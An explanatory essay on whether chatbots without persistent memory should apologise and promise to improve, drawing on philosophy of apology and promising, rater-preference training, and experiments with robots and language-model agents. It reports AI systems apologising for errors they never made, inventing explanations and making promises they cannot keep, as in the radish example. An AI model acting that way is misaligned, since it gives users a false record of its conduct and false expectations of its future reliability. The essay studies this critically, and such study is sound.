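# Apologies and promises of improvement from chatbots that lack persistent memory

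## What a human apology contains, and how raters come to judge a chatbot's

A chatbot is a program that converses with users in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When a user points out a mistake, the chatbot often replies much as a person would, by expressing regret, admitting fault and promising to do better. The philosophers Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz collected examples from several products in *Chatbot apologies* (2025). Some were boilerplate, but others closely fitted the occasion. For example, when a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, the reply included the words "a subconscious bias on my part".

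Apologies and promises of improvement are odd coming from chatbots, because many keep nothing from one conversation to the next. A person who says "I'll be more careful next time" can at least remember saying it, but a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has no way to keep that promise. Even so, the people whose judgements train it may prefer replies that contain one. Designers have roughly three options: let chatbots apologise as people do, have them correct the error plainly, or have them promise only what the system can do. Choosing between these requires some facts about chatbots and a fairly exact idea of what an apology is between people, since chatbots take the wording of their apologies from human ones.

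### One wrong sum and four replies

Suppose a user asks how many days lie between 3 March and 17 April. The chatbot answers 44, and the user correctly objects. There are 28 days from 3 March to 31 March and another 17 to 17 April, which makes 45. (Counting only 30 days in March gives 44.) Here are four possible replies, each with the right answer.

- Plain correction: "My answer was wrong. There are 45 days between 3 March and 17 April."
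- Correction with a stated cause: "My answer was wrong. There are 45 days. March has 31 days and I counted 30."
- Full contrition: "You're right, and I'm so sorry. That was my mistake, and I should have checked. There are 45 days. I'll be more careful next time."
- Limited commitment: "My answer was wrong. There are 45 days. I'll run any other date sums in this conversation in code."

A plain correction names the error and gives the right answer, with no regret and no promise. The stated cause adds a diagnosis, which may or may not be how the model arrived at 44. The contrite reply contains both ritual contrition and a promise of improvement, which are easy to confuse but can occur separately. Ritual contrition is the conventional regret and self-blame that people express because the occasion calls for it, as in "I'm so sorry" and "I should have checked." A promise of improvement is a statement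 that the speaker will avoid the same kind of error in future, as in "I'll be more careful next time." The limited commitment is also a promise, but it covers only what the system can do, in this case for the rest of one conversation.

### Remorse, blame and change

An apology between people usually has three parts: the speaker expresses remorse, accepts blame and commits to change. One part can easily occur without the others. The philosopher Nick Smith complains of researchers who count every "sorry" as an apology. His example in *Just Apologies* (2013) is "I'm sorry your grandmother passed away", where the speaker sympathizes but is not to blame. A driver can admit to causing a collision but feel no remorse, and a company can change a policy after complaints without admitting fault. Memory bears only on the commitment, because only that part concerns something the speaker has yet to do.

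*Talk is Cheap*, a dissertation on apologies by organisations, adds a fourth component, offers of reparation, to remorse, responsibility and what it calls promises of forbearance. Across its three studies, people recognised all four as possible parts of an organisation's apology but did not require all of them, and in some cases corrective action took the place of words.

Smith's own account is a good deal fuller. He declines to ask whether an utterance is or is not an apology, and asks how much apologetic meaning it carries, measured against what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind that one person can give another. Smith's *The categorical apology* (2005) proposed nine elements. From his 2008 book, *I Was Wrong*, Magnus and colleagues draw twelve features. In a categorical apology, the person apologising:

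1. acknowledges the facts of the case;
2. accepts responsibility for the wrong;
3. has the standing to accept it, having done the wrong personally;
4. acknowledges the harms actually at issue, and does not hide a serious one behind a lesser one;
5. identifies the moral principles that make those harms wrong;
6. shares those principles with the person harmed;
7. recognises that person as a moral agent;
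8. expresses unconditional regret;
9. delivers the apology to the person harmed, and not merely to onlookers;
10. commits to reform and redress;
11. has the right intentions, and is not just reciting what someone else dictated;
12. feels fitting emotions, such as sorrow, guilt and sympathy.

Hardly any real apology would score twelve. Smith recognises this, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of his later book, *Justice Through Apologies*, points out. He offers the list as a benchmark, not a definition. Most of it is too much for a miscounted date. A colleague who gave 44 would say "sorry, 45", and nobody would expect them to name the moral principle they had violated. Magnus and colleagues place a bank's recorded message to callers on hold at the opposite extreme, and call it a rote apology. The message acknowledges the delay and reaches the person delayed, but it has almost none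 of the other features, and music would serve about as well.

Judged on wording alone, the contrite reply about the dates is a better apology than the bank's. It contains an admission of the facts, an acceptance of responsibility, an expression of regret and a commitment, and it reaches the right person. Features 11 and 12 concern what lies behind the words, so the text alone cannot show whether they are present. Magnus and colleagues hold that nothing lies behind a chatbot's words, a claim that is contested in the philosophy of mind. The tenth feature, reform, can be assessed without resolving that dispute because it shows in behaviour.

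Smith's tenth feature of an apology is that "the apologizer will reform and forbear from reoffending over her lifetime" and will keep proving it whenever temptation returns. In *Who's Sorry Now*, an experiment on chatbot apologies, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) take reform to mean only that the offender will try not to reoffend. Someone who tries hard and fails has met this weaker commitment, though not Smith's. Both versions still require something of the offender after the apology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Smith's criteria labels reform and redress "post-apology", and Smith's own short list of questions to ask of any apology separately includes whether the offender promises not to do it again and whether she keeps that promise.

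*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, makes the same distinction. Its own list of twelve components includes "reform", the expressed resolve to improve, and "demonstration", which is following through. In its example, a café server glances at a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. Saying "I will keep my phone away" is reform, and putting the phone away is demonstration. A chatbot can easily produce reform in this sense, since it consists of words. For demonstration, the first exchange would have to affect how the chatbot answered a later date question.

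Smith's shorter version of the categorical apology leaves out feelings. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it consists of four imperatives: give a detailed account of what happened, accept blame, provide compensation and do not repeat the offence. Not everyone agrees that feelings belong in the full version either. The same journal's review of *I Was Wrong* cites the philosopher Richard Joyce, who holds that sincerity is usually desirable in an apology but never necessary. When an official apologises on behalf of an institution, Joyce thinks, people care less about the official's emotions than about whether the institution changes its behaviour. If that is the right comparison for a chatbot, its failure to reform would matter a good deal and its lack of remorse rather little.

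### Which parts people value most

Smith's list comes from reflection, but Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested a shorter one experimentally in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*. Its six components are an expression of regret, an explanation, an acknowledgement of responsibility, a declaration of repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. "Repentance" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Ohio State University's Fisher College of Business describes it as a declaration that the offence will not happen again, so it is the component that matches a promise of improvement.

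In the first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*, 333 adults took part online. Each played an accounting department manager who was hiring, and read about an applicant who had filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job, understating a client's income. Half read that the applicant had misunderstood the tax code, a failure of competence, and the other half that the applicant had known the return was wrong, a failure of integrity. The applicant's apology then contained one, three or all six of the components, and according to the news site PsyPost, the researchers told participants which ones. Participants rated the apology's effectiveness, credibility and adequacy on a five-point scale. The second experiment gave the same scenarios to 422 college students, but worded the apologies more as someone would say them.

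*The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), a release from Ohio State University, ranks acknowledgement of responsibility first and the offer of repair second, followed by a tie between regret, explanation and repentance, with the request for forgiveness last. The Association for Psychological Science gives a slightly different top three of responsibility, repair and explanation. Neither source places repentance, the promise not to repeat the offence, in the top two. Apologies with more components scored higher. Participants responded better to apologies for incompetence than to apologies for dishonesty, but the relative value of the six components was the same in both cases.

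The four replies about the dates all correct a miscount, which is a failure of competence, the kind that people forgive more readily. Each reply makes the repair by giving the right number, 45. "My answer was wrong" is arguably also an acknowledgement of responsibility, if a bare one; Lewicki's own advice was "Say it is your fault, that you made a mistake". So even the plain correction contains something of the two components that people valued most. The contrite reply mainly adds regret and a promise, which ranked in the middle. The earlier findings suggest that it would still score higher because it has more components, but a reply that replaced the promise with an explanation might do as well.

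That inference rests on experiments that have obvious limits for this purpose. Participants read the apologies rather than hearing them, judged a fictional stranger, and never learned whether the applicant filed another bad return. Everyone in the Lewicki experiments was also imagining the situation, and people may not be able to predict how an apology will affect them. The Association for Psychological Science points to experiments that David De Cremer and colleagues published in 2011, in which people behaved more trustingly when they imagined receiving an apology than when they received one.

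### What makes a promise

The commitment to change is a promise. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) gives nine conditions that must hold for someone to make a sincere promise by uttering a sentence. Several apply to any serious talk: both parties know the language, neither is acting or joking, and the words are ones that speakers conventionally use for the purpose. The rest are specific to promising.

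A speaker can promise only their own future acts. They can't promise to have done something or that another person will do something, though they can promise to see that the other person does it. The hearer must want the act done and the speaker must believe that they do, since otherwise the utterance is closer to a warning or a threat. It also must not be obvious to both of them that the speaker will do it anyway. In Searle's example, a happily married man who promises not to desert his wife next week is likely to cause her more anxiety than comfort.

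Two of Searle's conditions for promising concern the speaker's intentions. First, the speaker must intend to do the act. Searle does not list ability as a separate condition, because he thinks that anyone who intends to do something believes it is possible. He therefore requires the speaker to believe the act is possible, even if it is not. A man who promises to come on Tuesday, not knowing that the trains aren't running, has promised sincerely but will fail to come. Second, the speaker must intend the utterance to place him under an obligation to do the act. Searle calls this the essential condition, because to promise is to undertake an obligation.

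On this account, an insincere promise is still a promise. The liar does not intend to do the act but takes responsibility for intending it, which is why "I promise to do A but I do not intend to do A" is absurd. A chatbot's promise could fall short of even an insincere one, because a liar still intends his words to make him answerable. A system with no intentions would not meet that condition, and its output would have only the form of a promise. Ashktorab and colleagues set aside the same difficulty for apologies, because for their purposes it is enough that the words would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. The same approach will work for promises, since users read them and may rely on them.

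Unlike a promise, an expression of regret concerns something that has already happened and doesn't commit the speaker to doing anything further. It can be insincere, but it can't be broken later, as even a sincere promise can. So a user who gets a second wrong date can hold "I'll be more careful next time" against the chatbot in a way they can't hold "I'm so sorry" against it.

The wording of a sentence does not settle which act the speaker has performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a forecast or an order. Similarly, "I'll be more careful next time" might be a promise, a forecast or a mere courtesy, and Searle confined his analysis to explicit promises. But even a forecast gives the user an expectation, which may or may not be warranted.

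The limited commitment is more modest than the contrite reply, and it also comes closer to meeting Searle's conditions for a promise. "More careful" names no observable act, and "next time" may come in a conversation where the chatbot retains nothing from this one. "I'll run any other date sums in this conversation in code" names the period and an act the user would not have taken for granted. Whether the chatbot can do this depends on whether it has a tool for running code, which can be established without deciding whether machines have intentions.

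### What a chatbot has in front of it

A session is one conversation with a chatbot, from its first message until the user closes it or starts a new one. The context window is the text the model can read while it writes a reply, including the conversation so far. A promise to use code for date sums is therefore normally still in the window when the next date sum arrives in the same session. The model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds to what it reads, and ordinary conversation does not change them. A memory feature is software that saves notes or past chats and places some of them in the context window of a later session. Only some products have one, and users can often switch it off. Without it, a new session begins with the same weights and no record of the error or the promise. An example in Magnus and colleagues shows how little this affects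 the wording of an apology. In October 2024 a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer "the other day" had led to a loss of $130. The reply expressed regret, asked what the topic had been, and offered to "make sure I provide the correct information this time". Judging by that question, the disputed answer was not in the context window.

### How raters' choices enter training

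A rater is a person who compares or scores model replies, producing data that developers use in training or evaluation. In the usual arrangement the rater reads a conversation up to some point, say the user's objection to 44, and then two candidate replies, say the plain correction and the contrite one, and picks the better under the developer's guidelines. The records of such choices are preference data. The developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, r. A standard statistical formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into a predicted chance that a rater will choose reply A over reply B:

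P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns the highest probability it can to the choices that raters made. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies earn higher scores. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on the preference data directly.) This can lead the chatbot to use more of the wording that raters favour.

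Raters judge a reply as soon as it is written, so the preference data contain no record of whether the chatbot did better afterwards, and Smith's question of whether the offender keeps her promise never comes up. Raters also give the whole reply a single score. If they prefer the contrite reply to the plain correction, the score does not show whether they liked the regret, the admission of fault, the promise, or just the warmer tone.

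To find that out, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the reply fixed, which Ashktorab and colleagues did for part of the problem. They showed 162 people from Prolific, an online panel, conversations in which a fictional user named Alice catches a chatbot giving stereotyped career advice, inventing a citation and getting a reservation time wrong. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, with the repair identical in both. Each person made nine choices, three for each error, and also faced an attention check in which the chatbot stuck to its mistake. The apologies were rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), empathic or explanatory. On Smith's list, the empathic type emphasizes features 7, 8, 11 and 12, the explanatory type emphasizes features 1, 3 and 4, and neither emphasizes feature 10.

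## The case for apologising as people do

The case for a full apology rests on what users expect. People bring the habits of conversation to chatbots, so someone who has just received a wrong answer will expect an apology, as they would from a person. A chatbot that doesn't offer one will seem rude. This argument doesn't require the chatbot to be sorry, and Magnus and colleagues know of no scholar who has defended the view that chatbots can offer authentic apologies.

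### Social rules applied to computers

Much of the evidence for those habits predates current chatbots. People give more positive and less varied answers about an interviewer when he asks the questions himself than when a third party does. Nass and colleagues (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, ran two studies to test whether people extend the same courtesy to computers. In related work on computers as teammates, Nass reports that people do apply politeness norms to a computer that asks them for an evaluation. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer, and that they worked longer and did better work for it. The same experiment produced some evidence of retaliation.

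Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of such experiments and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". They argue that neither anthropomorphism nor a deliberate choice to be sociable can explain the results, so a user can know that a computer is a machine and still be polite to it. Researchers call this the computers-as-social-actors finding. Harland and colleagues take it as a premise of their review, because it lets them start from what is known about apologies between people and then look for where machines differ.

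Experiments on manners and returned favours show that people follow social rules with computers, but they do not show which rule applies when a chatbot miscounts a date, or whether that rule calls for an apology. The evidence that people retaliate against computers is closest to this case, since a user given a wrong answer has a reason to retaliate.

### What an apology does for the user

Harland and colleagues examined 85 articles from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems, 66 of them experiments with people. They sort the effects of an apology into three functions. The affective function is to comfort the person harmed and restore some of their dignity. The regulatory function is to reaffirm the standard the offender broke and so restore the offender's standing. The informative function is to tell the person what went wrong and what to expect from the offender in future. The regulatory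 function brings the offender's behaviour back towards what the other person expects, while the informative function brings those expectations closer to how the offender actually behaves.

In the reply about the dates, "I'm so sorry" is affective and "I should have checked" is regulatory, but neither explains how the error arose. A full apology would therefore also need the diagnosis about March, provided it is true.

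Some experiments support each function. Harland and colleagues describe one by Fratczak and colleagues (2021), in which an industrial robot moved suddenly and collided with the participant. When the robot apologised, people recovered more quickly, showed less stress at later sudden movements, and found the robot more predictable. In other experiments, people were more forgiving after an apology. Harland and colleagues also warn that an apology that makes users feel better without informing them can raise their expectations too far and lead them to rely on a system too much.

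Their twelve components of an apology are more specific. A speaker can put nine of them into words: a cue such as "sorry", responsibility, affirmation (naming the offence and its effect), explanation, moral admission, regret, reform, repair and a petition for forgiveness. The other three, dialogue, engagement and demonstration, show mainly in how the offender behaves. The evidence on single components is patchy, but one comparison is directly relevant to choosing between a plain correction and an apology. Kraus and colleagues (2023) and Pompe and colleagues (2022) compared messages such as "An error occurred" with the same message preceded by "Sorry", and people reported more trust when "Sorry" was included. Comparisons between whole apologies and other kinds of reply gave less consistent results, and in several experiments some participants objected to the machine apologising at all.

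The experiment by Kraus and colleagues gives less support to the view that chatbots should sound human throughout. They added three explanations to a robot's apology. Compared with the apology alone, "Something went wrong" made no difference, "I was confused for a moment" was worse, and only "my sensor information was unclear" was better. People seem to have welcomed the apology but disliked hearing a mechanical fault explained in human terms.

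Harland and colleagues don't think every apology needs all twelve components. Their café server, who spilt coffee on a customer's book, could simply say, "I am so sorry, that was careless of me. I will replace this." The server expresses regret, takes responsibility and offers repair, but makes no promise about the phone. So on the reviewers' account, a speaker can apologise properly for a small accident without promising to change.

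### A robot that brought the wrong drink

*Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) reports the most detailed early test of an apologising machine. The 317 participants watched a 30-second video of one of two robots, the fairly humanlike Snackbot or HERB, an arm on a wheeled base. They then read about Chris, who has a knee injury and asks the robot for a can of Coke. In all but the control versions, the robot brings Sprite instead, and Chris says, "OK, good. But I wanted a Coke."

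Lee and colleagues varied what the robot said next. With no recovery strategy, it said only "OK". The other three replies began "I thought this was Coke", after which the robot apologised for bringing the wrong drink, gave Chris the drink for free, or offered options: it could go back and try again, or Chris could show it a picture of a Coke. In half of the scenarios, the robot had warned beforehand that Coke might be hard to tell from other sodas. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, some of them on Chris's behalf.

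The error greatly reduced satisfaction, which averaged 4.64 when the robot brought Coke and 2.16 when it brought Sprite and said "OK". The recovery strategies made up some of the loss. In the table, an asterisk marks a mean that differs from "no strategy" at the 5% level or better.

| Rating after the error | No strategy | Apology | Compensation | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the service | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.68* | 2.36 |
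| Willingness to use it again | 2.66 | 3.06* | 2.99 | 3.12* |
| Politeness of the robot | 3.24 | 3.97* | 3.62* | 3.69* |
| Competence of the robot | 2.99 | 3.27* | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Trust in the robot | 2.84 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 2.79 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.40 | 3.72* | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Closeness to the robot | 2.79 | 3.16* | 2.81 | 2.85 |

Only the apology made the robot seem more competent and more likeable than when it said "OK". All three strategies began with the same admission, so the admission alone probably doesn't account for those gains, although Lee and colleagues compared each strategy only with "OK", not with the others. The apology had no reliable effect on trust, but the warning did. Trust averaged 3.01 with the warning and 2.73 without it.

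People who wanted a good relationship with whoever served them responded best to the apology, while those who cared more about efficiency and control were most satisfied when the robot gave them the drink for free. Lee and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell the two groups apart by whether a person greets it, because in their earlier work people who greeted a receptionist robot went on to treat it more sociably. A chatbot could presumably use the same clue.

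Newer research also supports compensation. Rosen Research Review's *When Robots Say Sorry* (2026) reports on customers who had met service robots in places such as hotels and airports. Their intentions towards the business were most favourable when the robot handled the recovery itself and offered an "economic apology", such as a discount or a voucher. A chatbot that has miscounted a number of days usually can't offer a voucher, but it can correct the count.

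The drink experiment uses a scenario about a single error, and it has two other limitations as a guide to wording chatbot replies. Chris never gets the Coke, whereas all four replies about the dates supply the correct answer, and words may matter less once the error is corrected. The robot also says "I apologize for bringing the wrong one" without promising to bring the right one next time, so the experiment supports saying sorry but provides no evidence about saying "I'll be more careful".

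### The promise as a courtesy

The promise to improve is the hardest part of a full apology to defend, because a chatbot without a memory feature will have no record of it in the next session. One defence is that nobody takes the promise literally. The best source for this defence is the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote about people, not machines.

Goffman's 1971 book has a chapter on remedial interchanges, in which people get past the small offences of daily life. EBSCO's summary, *Relations in Public by Erving Goffman*, lists accounts, apologies and requests as the devices they use. For Goffman, remedial work changes the meaning of an act, so that what others might have seen as offensive becomes acceptable. In an earlier version he set out four moves: someone challenges the offender, the offender makes an offering (such as an excuse or an apology), the offended person accepts it, and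 the offender gives thanks. A user who writes "that's wrong, count again" has made the challenge. The chatbot's "I'm sorry, I'll be more careful next time" is the offering, and the user accepts it by going on to the next question.

*Ritual Talk* (1989), an article on Goffman's treatment of conversation, finds two senses of "ritual" in his work: keeping everyday encounters running smoothly, and honouring the selves who take part in them. A defender of the full apology can appeal to both. The apology lets the conversation continue without resentment on either side, and it treats the user as someone whose time matters.

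People often make promises like this. A waiter brings the wrong dish to a tourist on the last night of her holiday and says, "It won't happen again," though both know she is flying home in the morning. He hasn't lied, and it would be very odd for her to hold him to it. In Searle's terms he has hardly promised at all, since neither of them thinks he has taken on an obligation. But he has treated her complaint as fair, and she would notice if he had brought the right dish and said nothing. Defenders of the ritual reading say the same of the chatbot's "next time".

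If they rely on Goffman, they also have to accept his view that apologies are proportional to offences. Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) observe that this claim is easier to make than to substantiate, because the parties may disagree about whether there was an offence. Someone who thinks an incident was bad luck will think no apology is due, and the injured party may let the offender off anyway. But even as a rough guide, proportionality counts against saying "I'm so sorry" for a calculation that was one day out, so the ritual defence supports something closer to the colleague's "sorry, 45".

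### When the formula stops being one

The waiter's words are a courtesy because the tourist knows enough to discount them, but chatbot users often don't know enough to discount a chatbot's promise. The promise reads the same whether or not the product has a memory feature. Some users may take "I'll be more careful next time" as politeness, and others as information about how the product works.

A simple test of whether a promise to improve is only a formula is to ask whether the user would act differently if the chatbot had said something that committed it to nothing, such as "thanks for catching that". Suppose a tenant is working out when to give notice. If she checks every date against a calendar whatever the chatbot says, the promise was a formula. But she has relied on it if she stops checking because the chatbot said it would be more careful, or if she trusts its answer in a new session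 the next day because of yesterday's correction. She may miss her deadline as a result, even if the promise was meant only as a ritual.

Philosophers of apology give another reason to doubt that the words have no effect. Bennett's *What Goes On When We Apologize?* (2022) argues that the practice of giving and demanding apologies rests on a belief that an apology changes the rights and responsibilities of those involved. On that view, the tenant who gets a second wrong date can also complain that the chatbot had said it would take care. The tourist has no such complaint, because nobody gave her a reason to expect anything.

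The research on social responses to computers doesn't settle how users interpret the promise. If people apply social rules mindlessly, they may discount the promise as a courtesy, as they do with the waiter. They may equally apply the rule that someone who promises to take care will probably take some. Experiments that Harland and colleagues describe offer some evidence for the second possibility. Users trusted a system more after it promised to do better and grew frustrated when it did not, and people don't usually feel let down by words they took as a courtesy.

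### Reform without demonstration

Harland and colleagues themselves object that a system must be able to attribute the fault, explain it and adapt its future behaviour to apologise properly. If it can neither say how it will change nor change, they consider its expression of reform "essentially an empty promise". They found no experiment with people that directly tested demonstration, in which the system says it will improve and then does. They also do not know how a promise works when both parties understand that they will not meet again, as in the waiter's situation. Much of the case for full apology therefore rests on research that did not test the effect of keeping the promise.

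A defender can concede all this about reform and still keep most of the apology. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost $130, the money was gone whether or not the system ever improved. The reply "I understand how frustrating it can be" at least acknowledged the loss, and asking for the topic gave the user a way to continue the conversation. In an experiment included in the review, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred an assistant that was sorry "for the inconvenience", which recognised the error's effect on the user, to one that was sorry "for the mishap".

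The acknowledgement has to be specific, and it loses its effect when repeated. Magnus and colleagues report an exchange in which a user asked the DuckDuckGo chatbot for links to its sources. The chatbot refused and apologised for "any inconvenience". Its second reply gave reasons for the refusal and ended with the same apology. When the user objected that the reasons made no sense, the chatbot withdrew them and apologised for the confusion they had caused. Only this third apology dealt with the user's complaint. Harland and colleagues likewise found that people enjoy being heard but dislike a system that repeats itself.

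This reply supports expressing regret and admitting fault, but it does little to support the promise to improve. "You're right, I'm sorry, that was my mistake. There are 45 days" acknowledges the user's trouble and lets the conversation continue, without misleading the tenant about how the chatbot will perform tomorrow. Other courtesies can also replace parts of the usual apology. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2022), when a system couldn't carry out a request because of its own limits, thanking the user won more forgiveness than apologising did. (Both versions also included a promise to improve, so the experiment doesn't show that the promise was unnecessary.) A defender of "I'll be more careful next time" can point out that some users trust a system more after hearing it, but without a memory feature the chatbot will be no better at tomorrow's date sum, so those users would have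 no good reason for the extra trust.

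## The case for correcting the error and not apologising

Magnus and colleagues object to both "I'm so sorry" and "I'll be more careful next time", so a defender of the full apology can't meet their objection by dropping only the promise. They argue that a chatbot cannot apologise at all, and that there is some danger in building chatbots that seem to. They don't recommend any particular wording after an error, but removing everything they object to from the contrite reply leaves something close to the plain correction.

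### More words than a recording

The argument starts from Smith's twelve features. Copilot's "I understand how frustrating it can be", written to the user who had lost $130, would have counted towards the last feature, fitting emotion, if a person had written it. Magnus and colleagues give the chatbot no credit for it because they think no feeling lies behind the words. Without the features that depend on a mind, Copilot's reply does about as well as the bank's hold message, though it looks like more of an apology because it is longer and mentions the user's problem.

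Smith offers his list as a benchmark, so a low score on it doesn't show that chatbots can't apologise. To argue that they can't, Magnus and colleagues turn to what a speaker needs in order to apologise. One simple argument is that assertion requires beliefs and an intention to communicate, that chatbots have neither, and that something which can't assert can't apologise. They are sympathetic to this argument but don't rely on it, because the philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne have argued that language models probably already have states that are at least somewhat like beliefs.

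Magnus and colleagues give two reasons why apologising is harder than asserting. An apology is a performative utterance, meaning that saying it in the right circumstances does something, as an umpire's call does. A person can report every fact about a mistake and still not have apologised for it. An apology also expresses an attitude that the speaker has about herself. If you hear a stranger say "I am angry", you conclude that she is angry, not that you are. Chatbots say "I" because their training data are full of first-person sentences, and Magnus and colleagues think that echoing other people's first-person language can't supply first-person attitudes.

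They conclude that even a sophisticated chatbot apology is at most a rote one, which stretches their own term a little. They introduced a rote apology as perfunctory and general-purpose, and Copilot's reply was not general-purpose. Ashktorab and colleagues, a group that includes all three philosophers, define a rote apology as entirely scripted and add that chatbots' apologies are not explicitly scripted. So "rote" in the conclusion must mean that the apology counts for little, however well it fits the occasion. This conclusion depends on nobody being behind the words to make them count, and a reader who thinks chatbots have something like intentions can reject it.

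### Pretending that a chatbot asserts or apologises

Perhaps users don't need a real apology and can treat the output as if it were one. Philosophers have defended a similar view of chatbots' factual statements. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call machine output "quasi-testimony" when users experience it as testimony and expect it to be true. Fintan Mallory describes talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that users can treat factual statements this way, but deny that the same approach works for a "quasi-apology".

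Their reason comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton's work on make-believe. A child who pretends that a couch is a fire engine cares about the fire engine, and a bathtub would do just as well. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is also pretending, since there is no hunter in the sky, but the pretence directs the friend to a real group of stars.

When a chatbot corrects its answer of 44 by saying "There are 45 days," the user can treat this as the statement of a speaker who knows about dates, which gives her a claim about the calendar that she can check and use. She can also treat "I'm so sorry" as a real apology and imagine a speaker who regrets the error, but she learns nothing more about the calendar or about why the chatbot answered 44.

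Magnus and colleagues consider a computer game character who apologises for stealing from the player's character. Playing along makes sense because the theft and the apology both belong to the game. If the character apologised for forgetting the player's real birthday, it is hard to see what the player would gain outside the game by pretending that the apology was real. Most people who consult a chatbot want to find out something about the world, so they don't have the player's reason to play along. The makers of companion chatbots don't present them as games either. Replika's website describes its product as "the AI companion who cares".

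This argument seems right about information, but it leaves out other benefits. In the industrial robot experiment that Harland and colleagues describe, people recovered from a collision more quickly when the robot apologised. That is a real benefit, even if it rests on a pretence. The argument also doesn't apply to the whole contrite reply, because "That was my mistake" concedes that 44 was wrong, which is a useful factual claim.

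Magnus and colleagues accept that a better system's apologies could be informative too. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, and did not apologise when it had made none, a user could learn from the apology how serious an error was. Whether current chatbots do this is an empirical question.

### Apologies for things that never happened

Magnus and colleagues say that chatbots tend to apologise because a user has complained, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did the same might be showing deference or trying to smooth things over, but nobody would give the apologies much weight.

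AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows ChatGPT apologising for mistakes it had not made. In a new conversation with no chat history, the writer told ChatGPT that it had recommended hiring a giraffe as chief executive. It apologised for having overlooked the candidate's lack of "opposable thumbs", and later for advising someone to trade a cow for three beans. ChatGPT may have been joining in an obvious joke in those cases, but it also apologised when the writer complained, quite plausibly, that it had told her to plant radishes too late in the season. It explained that it had given timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. It had never given the advice, so it had invented the explanation for the error, and its promise could have no effect on a new conversation.

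More recent models show a related pattern when they deal with each other. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In the standard version of their experiment, each player received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received none and the other player received 10. The researchers told two agents running on the same model how the previous round had gone. Each agent decided whether to apologise, in no more than 30 words, then saw the other's decision and chose its next move.

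Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated and there was nothing to apologise for. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited, yet kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of the other agent's penalty. After one side had defected, mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised and offered this compensation, but not when Claude or Mistral did.

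An apology in a game may be a tactic, and the agents had done nothing to regret because the researchers had made up the previous round. Still, the results are evidence against treating a model's apology as a sign that it was at fault. They also suggest that Magnus and colleagues generalise too far if they mean that no chatbot's apology can indicate how it will behave. For some models, an apology that required a sacrifice was associated with cooperation, though an ordinary "I'm so sorry" to a user requires none.

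This explains the paper's subtitle, *Beyond bullshit*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The label doesn't quite fit apologies, because they are not true or false, but an apology does imply a record of who did what to whom, and the record implied by the radish apology was false.

### After the chat window closes

On this account, accepting an apology presupposes that whoever apologises can answer for what they did and credibly commit to doing better. Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot could meet this condition even if it had beliefs and intentions, because it can't make plans or sustain a relationship over time.

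Part of the reason is memory. Magnus and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many products prompted users to start a new chat for a new topic and kept no context once the user closed the window. Better versions could draw on earlier conversations, but free versions could not, and a user might turn the feature off for privacy. So people may not have access to memory, or may not know whether they do.

Magnus and colleagues add that a later improvement would not vindicate the apology. If the chatbot gets next week's date sum right, that "does not indicate a change of heart", or a decision that the apology expressed. The developer may have released a new model. If the chatbot has a memory feature, a saved note about the length of March might have helped, and the first exchange would then have contributed to the improvement. Magnus and colleagues could still deny that the chatbot had resolved to do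 anything, but a user who only wants correct dates has little reason to care whether it had.

A lack of memory also counts more heavily against promises than against regret. A man with severe amnesia can be truly sorry that he stepped on your foot, even though he will forget it within the hour, but he can't credibly promise to watch his step next week. Similarly, the case against a chatbot without memory saying "I'll be more careful next time" holds even if the chatbot can be sorry, while the case against "I'm so sorry" needs the further claim that it can't.

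### What the extra sentences give the user

Plain correction gets the user to the answer sooner, which is a practical advantage whatever one believes about minds. The contrite reply about the dates has 25 words, and the user reads 15 of them before reaching the four that give the answer. In the plain correction, she reads four words before reaching it. On a screen the difference is a few seconds, which hardly matters once. It matters more in a spoken reply, or to someone correcting a long document who gets the same preamble every time.

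The extra words would be worth reading if they helped her, so it is worth going through them one at a time.

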